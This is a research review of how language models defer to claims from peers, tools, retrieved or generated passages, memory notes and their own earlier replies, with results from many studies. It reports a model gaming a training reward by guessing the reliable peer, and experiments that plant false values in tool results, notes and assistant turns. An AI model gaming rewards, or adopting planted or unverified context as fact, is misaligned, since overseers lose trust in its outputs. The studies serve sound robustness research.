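On Math500 with answers only, splitting the work into stages raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 73.0% to 75.7%, and adding a reward for naming the reliable peer raised it to 81.1%. When the peers also supplied their reasoning, splitting the work raised accuracy from 86.5% to 94.6%, and adding the reward raised it to 100%. With answers only, adding the reward without splitting the work reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model learned to earn the reward by guessing the reliable peer from the new answers. This drop is the clearest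 evidence that hiding those answers in the first stage matters.

The researchers also tested larger models with four peers, on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They trained only the two smallest models and gave the others the two-stage prompts. In one version, the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly, which is close to context contamination without an attacker. With answers only, the trained Qwen 3 4B scored 70.0% on GPQA, compared with 42.5% when it saw the same peers without a history. GPT-5.2 rose from 90.0% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.0% to 85.0%, a change of two questions each. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the Gemini models gained little because the strongest peer shared their knowledge, so they learned nothing new even when they judged its reliability correctly.

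The gains were often larger when three of the four peers deliberately argued for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score on GPQA rose from 90.0% to 100%. However, the fourth peer was always right in this version, so a model that just copied it would also have scored 100%.

The swap test had a very different result under the new method. With answers only and no requirement to name a peer, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7% on MMLU-Pro. It now followed the record so closely that it scored far below the 85.6% it got alone. GPT-5 mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%, so it apparently still checked the trusted peer's answer.

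A break-even calculation like the earlier ones shows when such reliance is worthwhile. Compared with answering alone, Gemini 3 Flash gained 11.1 points when the trusted peer was right and lost 38.9 when it was wrong. Consulting the peers therefore paid only if the trusted peer stayed right more than

$$\frac{38.9}{38.9 + 11.1} \approx 78\%$$

of the time. When the model had to name the most reliable peer first, the figure was about 61%. (Both figures assume that another peer has the right answer whenever the trusted one is wrong, as in the swap test.) Five right answers out of five warrant an estimate of 86%, so the reliance could still have paid on average. It would stop paying if the trusted peer became less accurate and the model kept using its old profile, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

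Another approach is to keep the record in a separate memory and update it by calculation. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) starts every adviser at an estimated reliability of ½, then raises the estimate after verified correct answers and lowers it after errors. It also estimates how reliable each adviser is on questions similar to the current one, which could prevent the overly broad trust seen in the river village. The method depends on someone verifying the past answers.

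### Misjudging a source and failing to act

A model may give a source the wrong weight because it misjudges the source's reliability, or because it judges correctly but fails to act on that judgement. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these two failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model a particular news site's answer and asked, "What do you think now?" The site's answer was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value.

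The 132 news sites differed widely in reliability, according to a score that combined several established ratings, but this had almost no effect on how much the models revised their answers. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim about the same question, the models revised their answer more for the better site only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Newer and larger models were better at keeping correct answers but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected the revisions slightly more than its reliability did.

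To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before revising their answers. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so they were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The size of the revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings, so the models also used their own ratings only in part. The researchers compare the 0.46 with a maximum of 1, which somewhat overstates this second failure. Even a model that weighed every source perfectly could score below 1, because the size of a revision also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer.

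Asking for a rating first helped a little, raising the correlation between the revisions and the sites' real reliability from about 0.03 to 0.09. As in Epistemic Context Learning, the model relied more on what it knew about a source when it had to state a judgement before answering.

If the prompt states a source's accuracy, the model doesn't have to estimate it, so any remaining error lies in how the model uses the figure. Guo and colleagues tested two small models this way, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. Both moved towards a suggested answer when the stated accuracy was no better than chance, and even when it was 0%, which should have ruled the answer out. They could use more direct negative evidence. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

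Much stronger models can also take a track record into account and still not choose the best action. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven recent models on 324 simulated tasks with an unreliable partner. At each of three points, the model could choose among actions such as relying on the partner, checking its work, helping it or taking over. The prompts specified all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three points in 97% of the tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 57% for Qwen3.8 27B.

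In one task, the model had to choose a contract for its partner. The best choice was a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance contract after it had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models adjusted their choices to the partner's record but bought too much protection each time. Claude Sonnet 5 also bought a check in 29 of 32 tasks where checking cost more than it was worth.

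For 24 of the tasks, Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the partner's record. This corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors, but the model also made five new ones.

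## Does the form of a claim matter when its author is not named?

Most AI-written text reaches a model without a label naming its author, so any special influence it has must come from its wording or how the context presents it. Models often favour such text, mainly when it closely fits the question or reads well, but there is little evidence that they recognise and prefer their own writing. They are also more likely to accept an unsupported claim when the task presents it as a record to consult.

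### Generated and retrieved passages

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models two passages that supported different answers to the same question. A model had written one, and a search system had retrieved the other from Wikipedia. The researchers built the test in three steps:

1. For each question, they retrieved the best-matching Wikipedia passage and had a model write a background passage of about the same length.
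2. The model under test answered the question twice, once from each passage.
3. They kept the question only if each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two was correct.

In the main experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each read a retrieved passage and a passage that the same model had written, in random order. When only the generated passage was right, the models answered correctly 71% to 95% of the time. When only the retrieved passage was right, they answered correctly 15% to 22% of the time, although they had answered all of these questions correctly from that passage alone.

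Some preference for the generated passage was reasonable for GPT-4. Among its conflicts on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the generated passage was right 1,120 times and the retrieved one 763 times. Always following the generated passage would have given a score of 59%. GPT-4 scored about 61%, so it gained almost nothing from comparing the two. The same preference was not justified for Llama 2 7B, because its generated passages were right in only 51% of conflicts. It scored about 47%, slightly worse than if it had always followed either kind of passage.

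To look for causes, Tan and colleagues measured how often the final answer matched the one from the generated passage (ρ_gen) and the one from the retrieved passage (ρ_ret), and combined the two:

$$\text{DiffGR} = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}} + \rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model always follows the generated passage, and a score of −1 means it always follows the retrieved one. On questions where only the retrieved passage is right, the ideal score is −1.

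A model may favor its own passage because the passage repeats the answer it would give anyway. To test this, the researchers asked the models each question without any passage and kept only the cases where this answer differed from both passages' answers. GPT-3.5 still followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, a score of 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the filtering. It returned to its earlier answer in fewer than 1% of cases.

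This rules out agreement with the model's first answer, but several answers may be plausible to a model. Kawada and Kellis found that when Gemma 4 31B was shown the wrong arithmetic answer it most often produced itself, it accepted that answer 65% of the time. It accepted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A passage the model wrote may contain an error of the first kind, even if the model gives a different answer when asked directly.

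Similarity to the question was more clearly linked to the models' preference. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and the models generally preferred them more strongly when this difference was larger. But the researchers couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it, so this evidence is only correlational.

Search systems often cut articles into blocks of fixed length, which may begin or end in the middle of a thought. To test whether completeness matters, Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages and cut these to the length of the retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, among GPT-3.5's answers that matched either the generated or the retrieved passage, 88% matched the generated one when it was complete and 74% when it was cut. For Llama 2 13B, the share fell from 80% to 63%. Whether the cut came at the end of a sentence or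 in the middle made little difference. On the second set of questions, GPT-3.5's share fell only from 82% to 79%.

### The same facts in different words

If models favour generated passages because those passages fit the question, the preference should shrink when an AI only rewords a human's passage. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The models paraphrased human-written passages without changing the facts, then answered questions given both versions and identified the one they had used. Neither model consistently chose its own paraphrase, and Llama tended to choose the human's version.

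The researchers then had the models write new passages from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 chose these over the human-written passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. Llama chose them 38% and 57% of the time. Each figure comes from only about 100 passages. Still, GPT-3.5's results support the idea that text written for the question is more persuasive than text an AI has only rephrased.

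The task also matters. Both models scored AI-written passages higher when Chen and colleagues asked for a general rating of quality. When asked instead how well a passage would help answer the question, Llama still preferred AI-written passages, but GPT-3.5's preference was no longer significant. Other work on AI judges shows a similar contrast. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that models judging writing quality did poorly on pairs of human and AI texts, consistent with earlier evidence that they tend to prefer the AI's. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a model judging documents' relevance to a search showed no strong bias towards versions rewritten by an AI.

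Models show a much larger preference when they choose between sales descriptions. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models recommend one of two items, one described by a human and the other by an AI. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the final version of this experiment, which covered products, research papers and films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

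The same five models had written the AI descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether each one especially favoured its own. Let *y* be how often model *j* chooses a description by model *i* over the human's. The analysis splits this rate into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is how much the writer's text appeals to every model, and *b* is how much the choosing model favors AI text in general. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own text, and *e* is the remaining error. Across the three kinds of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points. These models therefore seem to share a preference for AI-written text, with at most a slight extra preference for their own.

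The same calculation on Tan and colleagues' results gives a larger preference for a model's own passages. But Żatuchin points out that those passages also express the model's existing beliefs, whereas the product descriptions all draw on the same facts. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest.) All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a description is not the same as believing a claim. But if the shared preference extends to factual text, having another company's model review an AI-written passage won't remove the advantage the passage gets from its style.

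### Search systems can favour AI text too

A search system selects which passages enter the context. Many modern systems convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how well the numbers match. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 such systems on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with AI versions of the same content. The five systems trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the AI versions on every dataset, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The results for the other eight were mixed.

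Training on relevance appears to cause the bias. The researchers took three systems without such training and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. All three then ranked AI text higher relative to human text than they had before. In one system's rankings on MS MARCO itself, the share of the top five places held by human-written passages, with higher places counting for more, fell from 69% to 47% after training.

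Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found a similar reversal in the search system Contriever. On a set of scientific claims, the original version ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries and a relevant AI version first for 22.7%. For the version trained on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the search systems learn a shortcut. Passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and predictable than the rest of the collection, and so does AI-written text. Predictability alone explains little, because its correlation with the systems' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03 (on a measure where lower values mean more predictable text). Xion and Nejdl also found that a measure of predictability taken from the search systems themselves matched relevance at a rate close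 to chance. The shortcut probably also involves other features of style. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the component shared by relevant passages and AI text from the numbers that represent each passage.

### When a claim looks like a calculation

Even when a claim is a single number, its presentation can make models more likely to accept it. Kawada and Kellis gave nine open models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, either as the output of a tool or in a sentence from the user. All nine accepted the wrong answer more often from the tool. It mattered little whether the tool was called a calculator or Python, but the user's wording had a larger effect. In the median model, acceptance was about 18 percentage points lower when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" than when the user wrote "my calculator showed".

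Tool results also made the models discount what they had worked out themselves. Kawada and Kellis describe the change in a model's odds on the right answer over the claimed one roughly as

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = w \times \log(\text{initial odds}) + \text{effect of the claim}$$

By Bayes' rule, *w* should be 1, because new evidence adds to the old without erasing it. The measured values were 0.30 to 0.85 when the claim came from a user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. For Gemma 4 31B, they were 0.61 and 0.42. If that model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, those odds fall to about 16 to 1 after a user's claim and about 7 to 1 after a tool result, before counting the claim itself as evidence.

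Anyone who can write the text can gain this advantage. If a model saves "the lookup returned 137" in its notes, the number has the authority of a lookup, whether or not one took place.

### Bronder's three studies

Bronder tested whether a record format could give this kind of authority to a claim with no support, like the saved guess about a customer's enterprise plan. In the colour-code task, Claude Opus 5 could name an item's code or abstain. The user's first message told it to retrieve a particular record, which arrived as a tool result. In some conversations this record gave the item's code. In others the record was about a different item, and an earlier assistant message gave the code instead.

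| Study | Where the false code appeared | Times the model adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | Earlier assistant message | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Plain text, announced in advance | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | Tool result, announced in advance | 57 of 60 |

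(Two further trials with the assistant message could not be scored, because the model tried to call a tool instead of answering.)

After the first two studies, models seemed to defer more to tool results than to ordinary text. Bronder had set the criterion for the second study in advance, and a gap as large as the one in that study would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

But the assistant message was a weak comparison because the model ignored it, abstaining in all 34 scorable trials with that message, including the 12 where the code was correct. This may be because the user had asked for a record, which only the tool result supplied, and nothing in the task told the model to rely on a passing remark by the assistant.

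In the third study, Bronder gave the plain text the same standing as the tool result. The user named both records in advance and told the model to inspect them. The records then appeared together in the final user turn with the same fields, and only one concerned the item in question. The model now adopted the false code every time it appeared in plain text. The code therefore did not have to come from a tool result for the model to adopt it, and the earlier gap may have come from what the task told the model to consult.

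Both rates were close to the ceiling, so this doesn't show that tool results and plain text are equally persuasive. The third study used different instructions and a different arrangement of messages, so its rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Kawada and Kellis did find an advantage for tool results, but on problems where the models had some idea of the answer themselves, whereas Bronder's model could rely only on the record. All three studies used one model and one artificial task.

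### Marking a note as unchecked

Developers could try to keep a note's uncertain origin visible. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, recommends that each memory carry its source, author, supporting evidence and confidence. Without these, a later check can examine the note's content but not its basis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a tentative finding can lose its qualifications when an agent condenses its memory.

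Bronder tested a label of this kind by adding ten fields to the record, including an "unchecked" status and a notice that "retrieval is not verification". The model adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials with the extra fields and 14 without them. When the record was right, the model chose its code in 3 of 12 trials with the extra fields and 11 without them.

Nothing in the conversation could show whether a record was true, so it must be by chance that the label seemed to harm only the use of true records. It makes more sense to combine true and false records. In total, the model followed 25 of 36 ordinary records and 18 of 36 marked ones, a difference that could also be due to chance. At best, the label made the model more cautious about every record. Bronder added all ten fields at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of the word "unchecked". Even the ordinary record contained a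 field that described its basis as "INFERRED".

Guo and colleagues found a similar partial effect in small open models. When they quoted an outside excerpt that suggested an answer and warned the models not to trust it, the excerpt had less influence but still moved the models towards that answer.

### Checking the claim

A reliable check worked much better than a warning. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that could look up the correct code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, including the 96 with a false code in the context. But the tool was free and always right, and the prompt invited the model to use it, so the run doesn't show how often a model would check a memory note when checking is slow, expensive or optional.

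Agents often have no such authority to consult and must judge a note by the conversation it came from. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) studied 400 notes that memory systems had written from long dialogues. Between 17% and 21% of the notes lacked support even after a search of the earlier conversation. A note can combine true facts into an unsupported claim. For example, it may say that a user moved to Boston for a new job when the user mentioned the job and the move but never said that one was the reason for the other.

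Liu and Zhao had three models decide which notes to store, and these let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. With passages from the wider conversation to consult, Qwen3-30B accepted 90% of the supported notes and 81% of the unsupported ones. Its check therefore reduced the share of unsupported notes in memory only from about 20% to 18%. (The researchers' own labels also came from models, with a further blinded review where two assessments disagreed.)

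Stricter checking could also reject more valid notes, as Liu and Zhao found when they made the checking model verify more details, all of them true. When they tested how the notes were used later, both distorted and missing notes led to worse answers.

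## Do models defer to what is written in their own earlier turns?

A chat model reads the earlier assistant messages at every turn, but another model may have written them. For example, when a user switches models halfway through a conversation, the second model receives the first model's replies as assistant messages, with nothing to show that it didn't write them.

A model can sensibly rely on its own earlier reply when that reply records a long calculation, or a search whose results are no longer in the context. If the reply was only a guess, rereading it adds no evidence.

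### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Philippe Laban and colleagues, whose "are you sure?" test came up earlier, also split complete questions into fragments and had a simulated user supply them over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, according to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), even though the conversations had only about eight turns. Laban and colleagues mainly blamed the models' tendency to guess missing details and attempt a full solution too early. The guess stays in the context and can influence every later reply.

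In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 103 of Laban's split mathematics problems. They kept all the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]". Accuracy partly recovered, so the earlier replies were probably one of several causes of the decline.

In one of these problems, John cuts 80% of an 80-foot tree into 4-foot logs, gets five planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 each. When the user had mentioned only the tree's height, Qwen3-4B assumed a cylinder 10 inches across and miscalculated its volume. The assumed diameter would have cancelled out of an exact calculation, but the model carried the wrong volume through four more turns, arrived at 16.3 logs, and concluded that John earns $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it found 16 logs and the correct answer of $96.

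### What carries over in real conversations

These mathematics problems suit the removal of replies unusually well, because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In real conversations, people also refer to what the model wrote. Huang and colleagues therefore took 350 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had four models write new replies from the second turn onwards. Each model saw either the full history or one of four reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. (A researcher who checked 80 of its verdicts on quality agreed with 74.)

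The table shows how many of the four models did at least about as well with the reduced history as with the full one. A model that did slightly better with the full history still counted as doing "about as well".

| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality of the reply | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
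| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of the text in earlier replies was therefore unnecessary, partly because 36.4% of users' later messages were new requests that made sense without the earlier conversation, but this doesn't show that the text did harm.

To look for harm, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%), in 59 conversations (39.3%), as worse because of something in an earlier reply. Huang and colleagues call this "context pollution" and distinguish five types. (The published counts add up to 103.)

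| Type | Replies | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | Continues an earlier task or assumption and misses the new instruction |
| Code carryover | 30 | Reuses faulty code, or the syntax of a language the user has dropped |
| Factual carryover | 27 | Repeats a false statement or treats it as true |
| Reasoning carryover | 6 | Repeats long-winded reasoning or quirks of style |
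| Formula carryover | 1 | Reuses a formula wrongly |

Only the factual errors and the formula are clear cases of deferring to a claim, and together they make up 3.8% of the replies. Many of the others look more like the model continuing what it was already doing.

In one example, an earlier reply contained code that used UMAP to plot complex data in two dimensions, with distances measured using the "jaccard" setting. The user then asked for t-SNE, a different method. GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept the "jaccard" setting, which Huang and colleagues describe as incompatible with t-SNE. Without the earlier replies, it wrote code that didn't use that setting.

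Corrections from the user don't always remove such leftovers. One user told GPT-5.2 that its code for an Android chart was wrong and supplied the right function names. The model agreed and changed the names but kept the invented locations from which its previous reply had tried to load the functions.

This study is especially relevant to deference between AIs because the earlier replies in its main experiment came from the original chat logs, and the WildChat conversations in the sample had taken place with GPT-4 models. In those conversations, GPT-5.2 was following replies that older models had written, and nothing in the context indicated that it hadn't written them itself.

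In a separate run, the models received their own replies as history instead of stored replies from GPT-4 models. Two of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better when their own replies were left out, although keeping the stored replies had helped them. The GPT-4 models may have written better replies. The comparison measures overall quality, so it can't show whether a model copies more errors from itself than from others.

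### Was it the content or the length?

Long contexts can make models less accurate regardless of their content. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues took the flagged replies of the three most common types and replaced every earlier assistant message with random Wikipedia passages of the same length, or random Python code for the coding cases. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies.

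The result is less informative than it looks. Random filler contains no relevant error that a model could carry over, so the problem was almost bound to disappear. The researchers also reran only replies that Claude had flagged. Some of these would probably not have been flagged again even with the original history, since models' replies vary from one run to the next and the flagging is imperfect. A better control would correct the error in the earlier reply and leave the rest unchanged.

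A model can apparently treat text as its own without believing it. In one response to the filler, GPT-5.2 wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologised for the unrelated text. It accepted the random passages as its own words because they were in assistant messages, but it didn't rely on them. Claude Opus 5 likewise ignored the unsupported code that Bronder placed in an earlier assistant message.

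### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment with a better control. They wanted to know why models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

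A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 98%, it has the same chance of completing about 34, so a small drop in accuracy can halve the length of the tasks a model can manage. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it falls as the task goes on.

The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. The first prompt lists common five-letter words and gives each a number between −99 and 99. Every later turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered directly.

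The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

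Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, a tendency to make more errors when the context contains the model's own earlier errors. Because the researchers supplied the earlier answers, the experiment shows that models respond to errors placed in their own turns, rather than to errors they generated.

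Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, so their size doesn't protect them from following a bad one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

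Self-conditioning is therefore a form of context contamination but not quite deference, because these models made new mistakes rather than adopting a particular false claim.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, provides a clearer case of deference. Qwen3-8B processed a long series of records and numbered each line of its output. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line of the model's earlier output after about 100 steps, raising its number by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its numbering was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later, although the jump was visible in its history.

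Continuing from the last number is normally a good strategy, and the alternative was to recount about 100 records. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after a single step. It therefore gave the reminder more weight than its own last line, but Serval repeated the reminder every time and didn't test whether one would have been enough.

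### What reasoning changes

Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode didn't self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may reduce the influence of those turns. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models never referred back to their previous answers. The models may therefore have avoided the effect of the earlier errors by ignoring those answers, without judging them to be wrong.

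Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the prompt told them to think step by step. Telling them to recheck the previous total at each turn helped early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Reasoning may also protect less in ordinary conversation. GPT-5.2 was using medium reasoning when it carried over the errors that Huang and colleagues counted. In the running-total task, the model can ignore its past replies and still work out the answer from the word list and the user's messages. But when a user asks for a change to the second paragraph of an earlier reply, the model has to use that reply.

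Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They estimate that it resembled the cause of about 20% of failures on the assistant benchmark GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. They made these estimates by reading descriptions of why each run failed. An agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be copying its history, but it may also just be unable to do better.

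### Does it matter whose words they are?

A model might follow an earlier reply because the reply is in the context, because it is in an assistant message, or because the model identifies it as its own. Kumaran and colleagues came closest to isolating the third reason. Their main experiments asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave it advice from another LLM, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

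The trials without advice are the clearest test, because the model learned nothing between its two answers. It never changed an answer it could see. When the answer was hidden, the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time, mostly because of random sampling and the altered prompt. Keeping an answer does no harm in itself, but the model also grew more confident, which shows unwarranted deference to its own guess. Its final confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average when the answer was visible, and almost exactly right when it was hidden.

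Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another LLM of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Gemma therefore seems to have favoured the visible answer because it took that answer to be its own. A model should instead favour another model's answer over its own, since only the other model's answer can add new evidence.

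Two further tests rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers replaced the model's answer to a trivial question with a wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. The preference for the visible answer also persisted with fictional cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favored visible answers. All of these models are well behind the current generation.

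Other evidence suggests that telling a model who wrote an answer matters less. Satla and Nagaraj tested 40 model versions, which corrected wrong answers about equally often whether the prompt attributed the answers to the model itself or to another assistant. However, those models were judging answers supplied by the prompt, while Gemma was defending an answer it had given itself.

The position of a mistake in the conversation can have a large effect without any statement about its author. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without a reasoning mode the same errors in two places. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply begins by answering 3. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

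$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The average blind spot was 64.5%, which means that a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

Trust may not explain this blind spot. The model responds to an error in the user's message in a new turn, but when the error is in its own reply, it is still in the middle of an answer that already looks finished. Tsui can't separate these two differences and draws a conclusion only about conversational role, not authorship. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models mostly failed to correct themselves because nothing prompted them to reconsider.

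Training may explain why models rarely prompt themselves to reconsider what they have written. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several datasets used for post-training. The typical example contained none in five conventional datasets, but 30 in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

The blind spot also applies mainly to errors that the experimenter planted or selected. When Tsui moved models' own mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may miss most of their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge to recognize them, wherever the mistakes appear.

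*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in code ratings. Models rated a patch as more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn than in a user's message, especially when the patch was wrong and the model rating it had written it. Authorship may therefore matter as well as position, which would make another model's words in the assistant role somewhat less persuasive than the model's own.

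### Removing or summarising earlier replies

If earlier replies spread errors, a developer can remove them before the model answers. Sinha and colleagues did this by keeping only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 12B then stayed accurate for longer, and shorter histories worked better. This suits a running total, where only the last figure matters, but most conversations also depend on earlier turns.

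A selective filter can keep the replies needed in later turns. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history. Using its predictions to filter the history, they kept over 99% of full-history performance with 87% of the text. The saving is modest, and the classifier predicted GPT-5's preferences only weakly.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* explains that removing the model's earlier turns helps if the user's messages contain everything the task requires, but fails if the next step depends on something that exists only in the model's turns. In a customer-service test with tools, those turns contained the results of earlier tool calls, and every model scored 0% without them.

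The same paper proposes a method called AC3, which rebuilds the context with the help of a second model:

1. The second model reads only the user's messages and writes down what the task is.
2. It compares the earlier replies with this description and notes what they got right and wrong.
3. If it finds a significant problem, it replaces the conversation with the description and the work it judged correct.

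The standard version of AC3 raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4% on programming questions split using Laban's method. The researchers selected difficult conversations and regenerated only the last reply, so the gain in everyday use would probably be smaller.

The replies had to be hidden in the first step. When the second model could see them while describing the task, it picked up the misunderstanding from them, and final accuracy on two of three kinds of question was lower than with no intervention. Telling it to consider only what the user had said didn't close the gap.

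An accurate summary of the whole conversation didn't match AC3's gains, presumably because it preserved the earlier misreading. Huang and colleagues had good results with one-sentence summaries, but they tested them in ordinary chats, where most replies contained no error worth removing and the main benefit was a shorter, more focused answer.

AC3 has not solved the problem for agents that use tools. It avoided the collapse to 0% in the customer-service test, but no version did better than leaving the full history in place. The cautious standard version scored 7 to 12 points lower, but with only three runs, that gap could be due to chance.

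## How do errors spread when models read one another's work?

Developers often have several models work on one task and read one another's output. In a discussion, a model sees its peers' answers to a question before settling on a final answer, so it can compare a wrong answer with the others and with its own. In a pipeline, each model receives only the text the previous model wrote and turns it into something else, such as a report, so it may have nothing to compare a wrong answer with.

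### Six peers who agree

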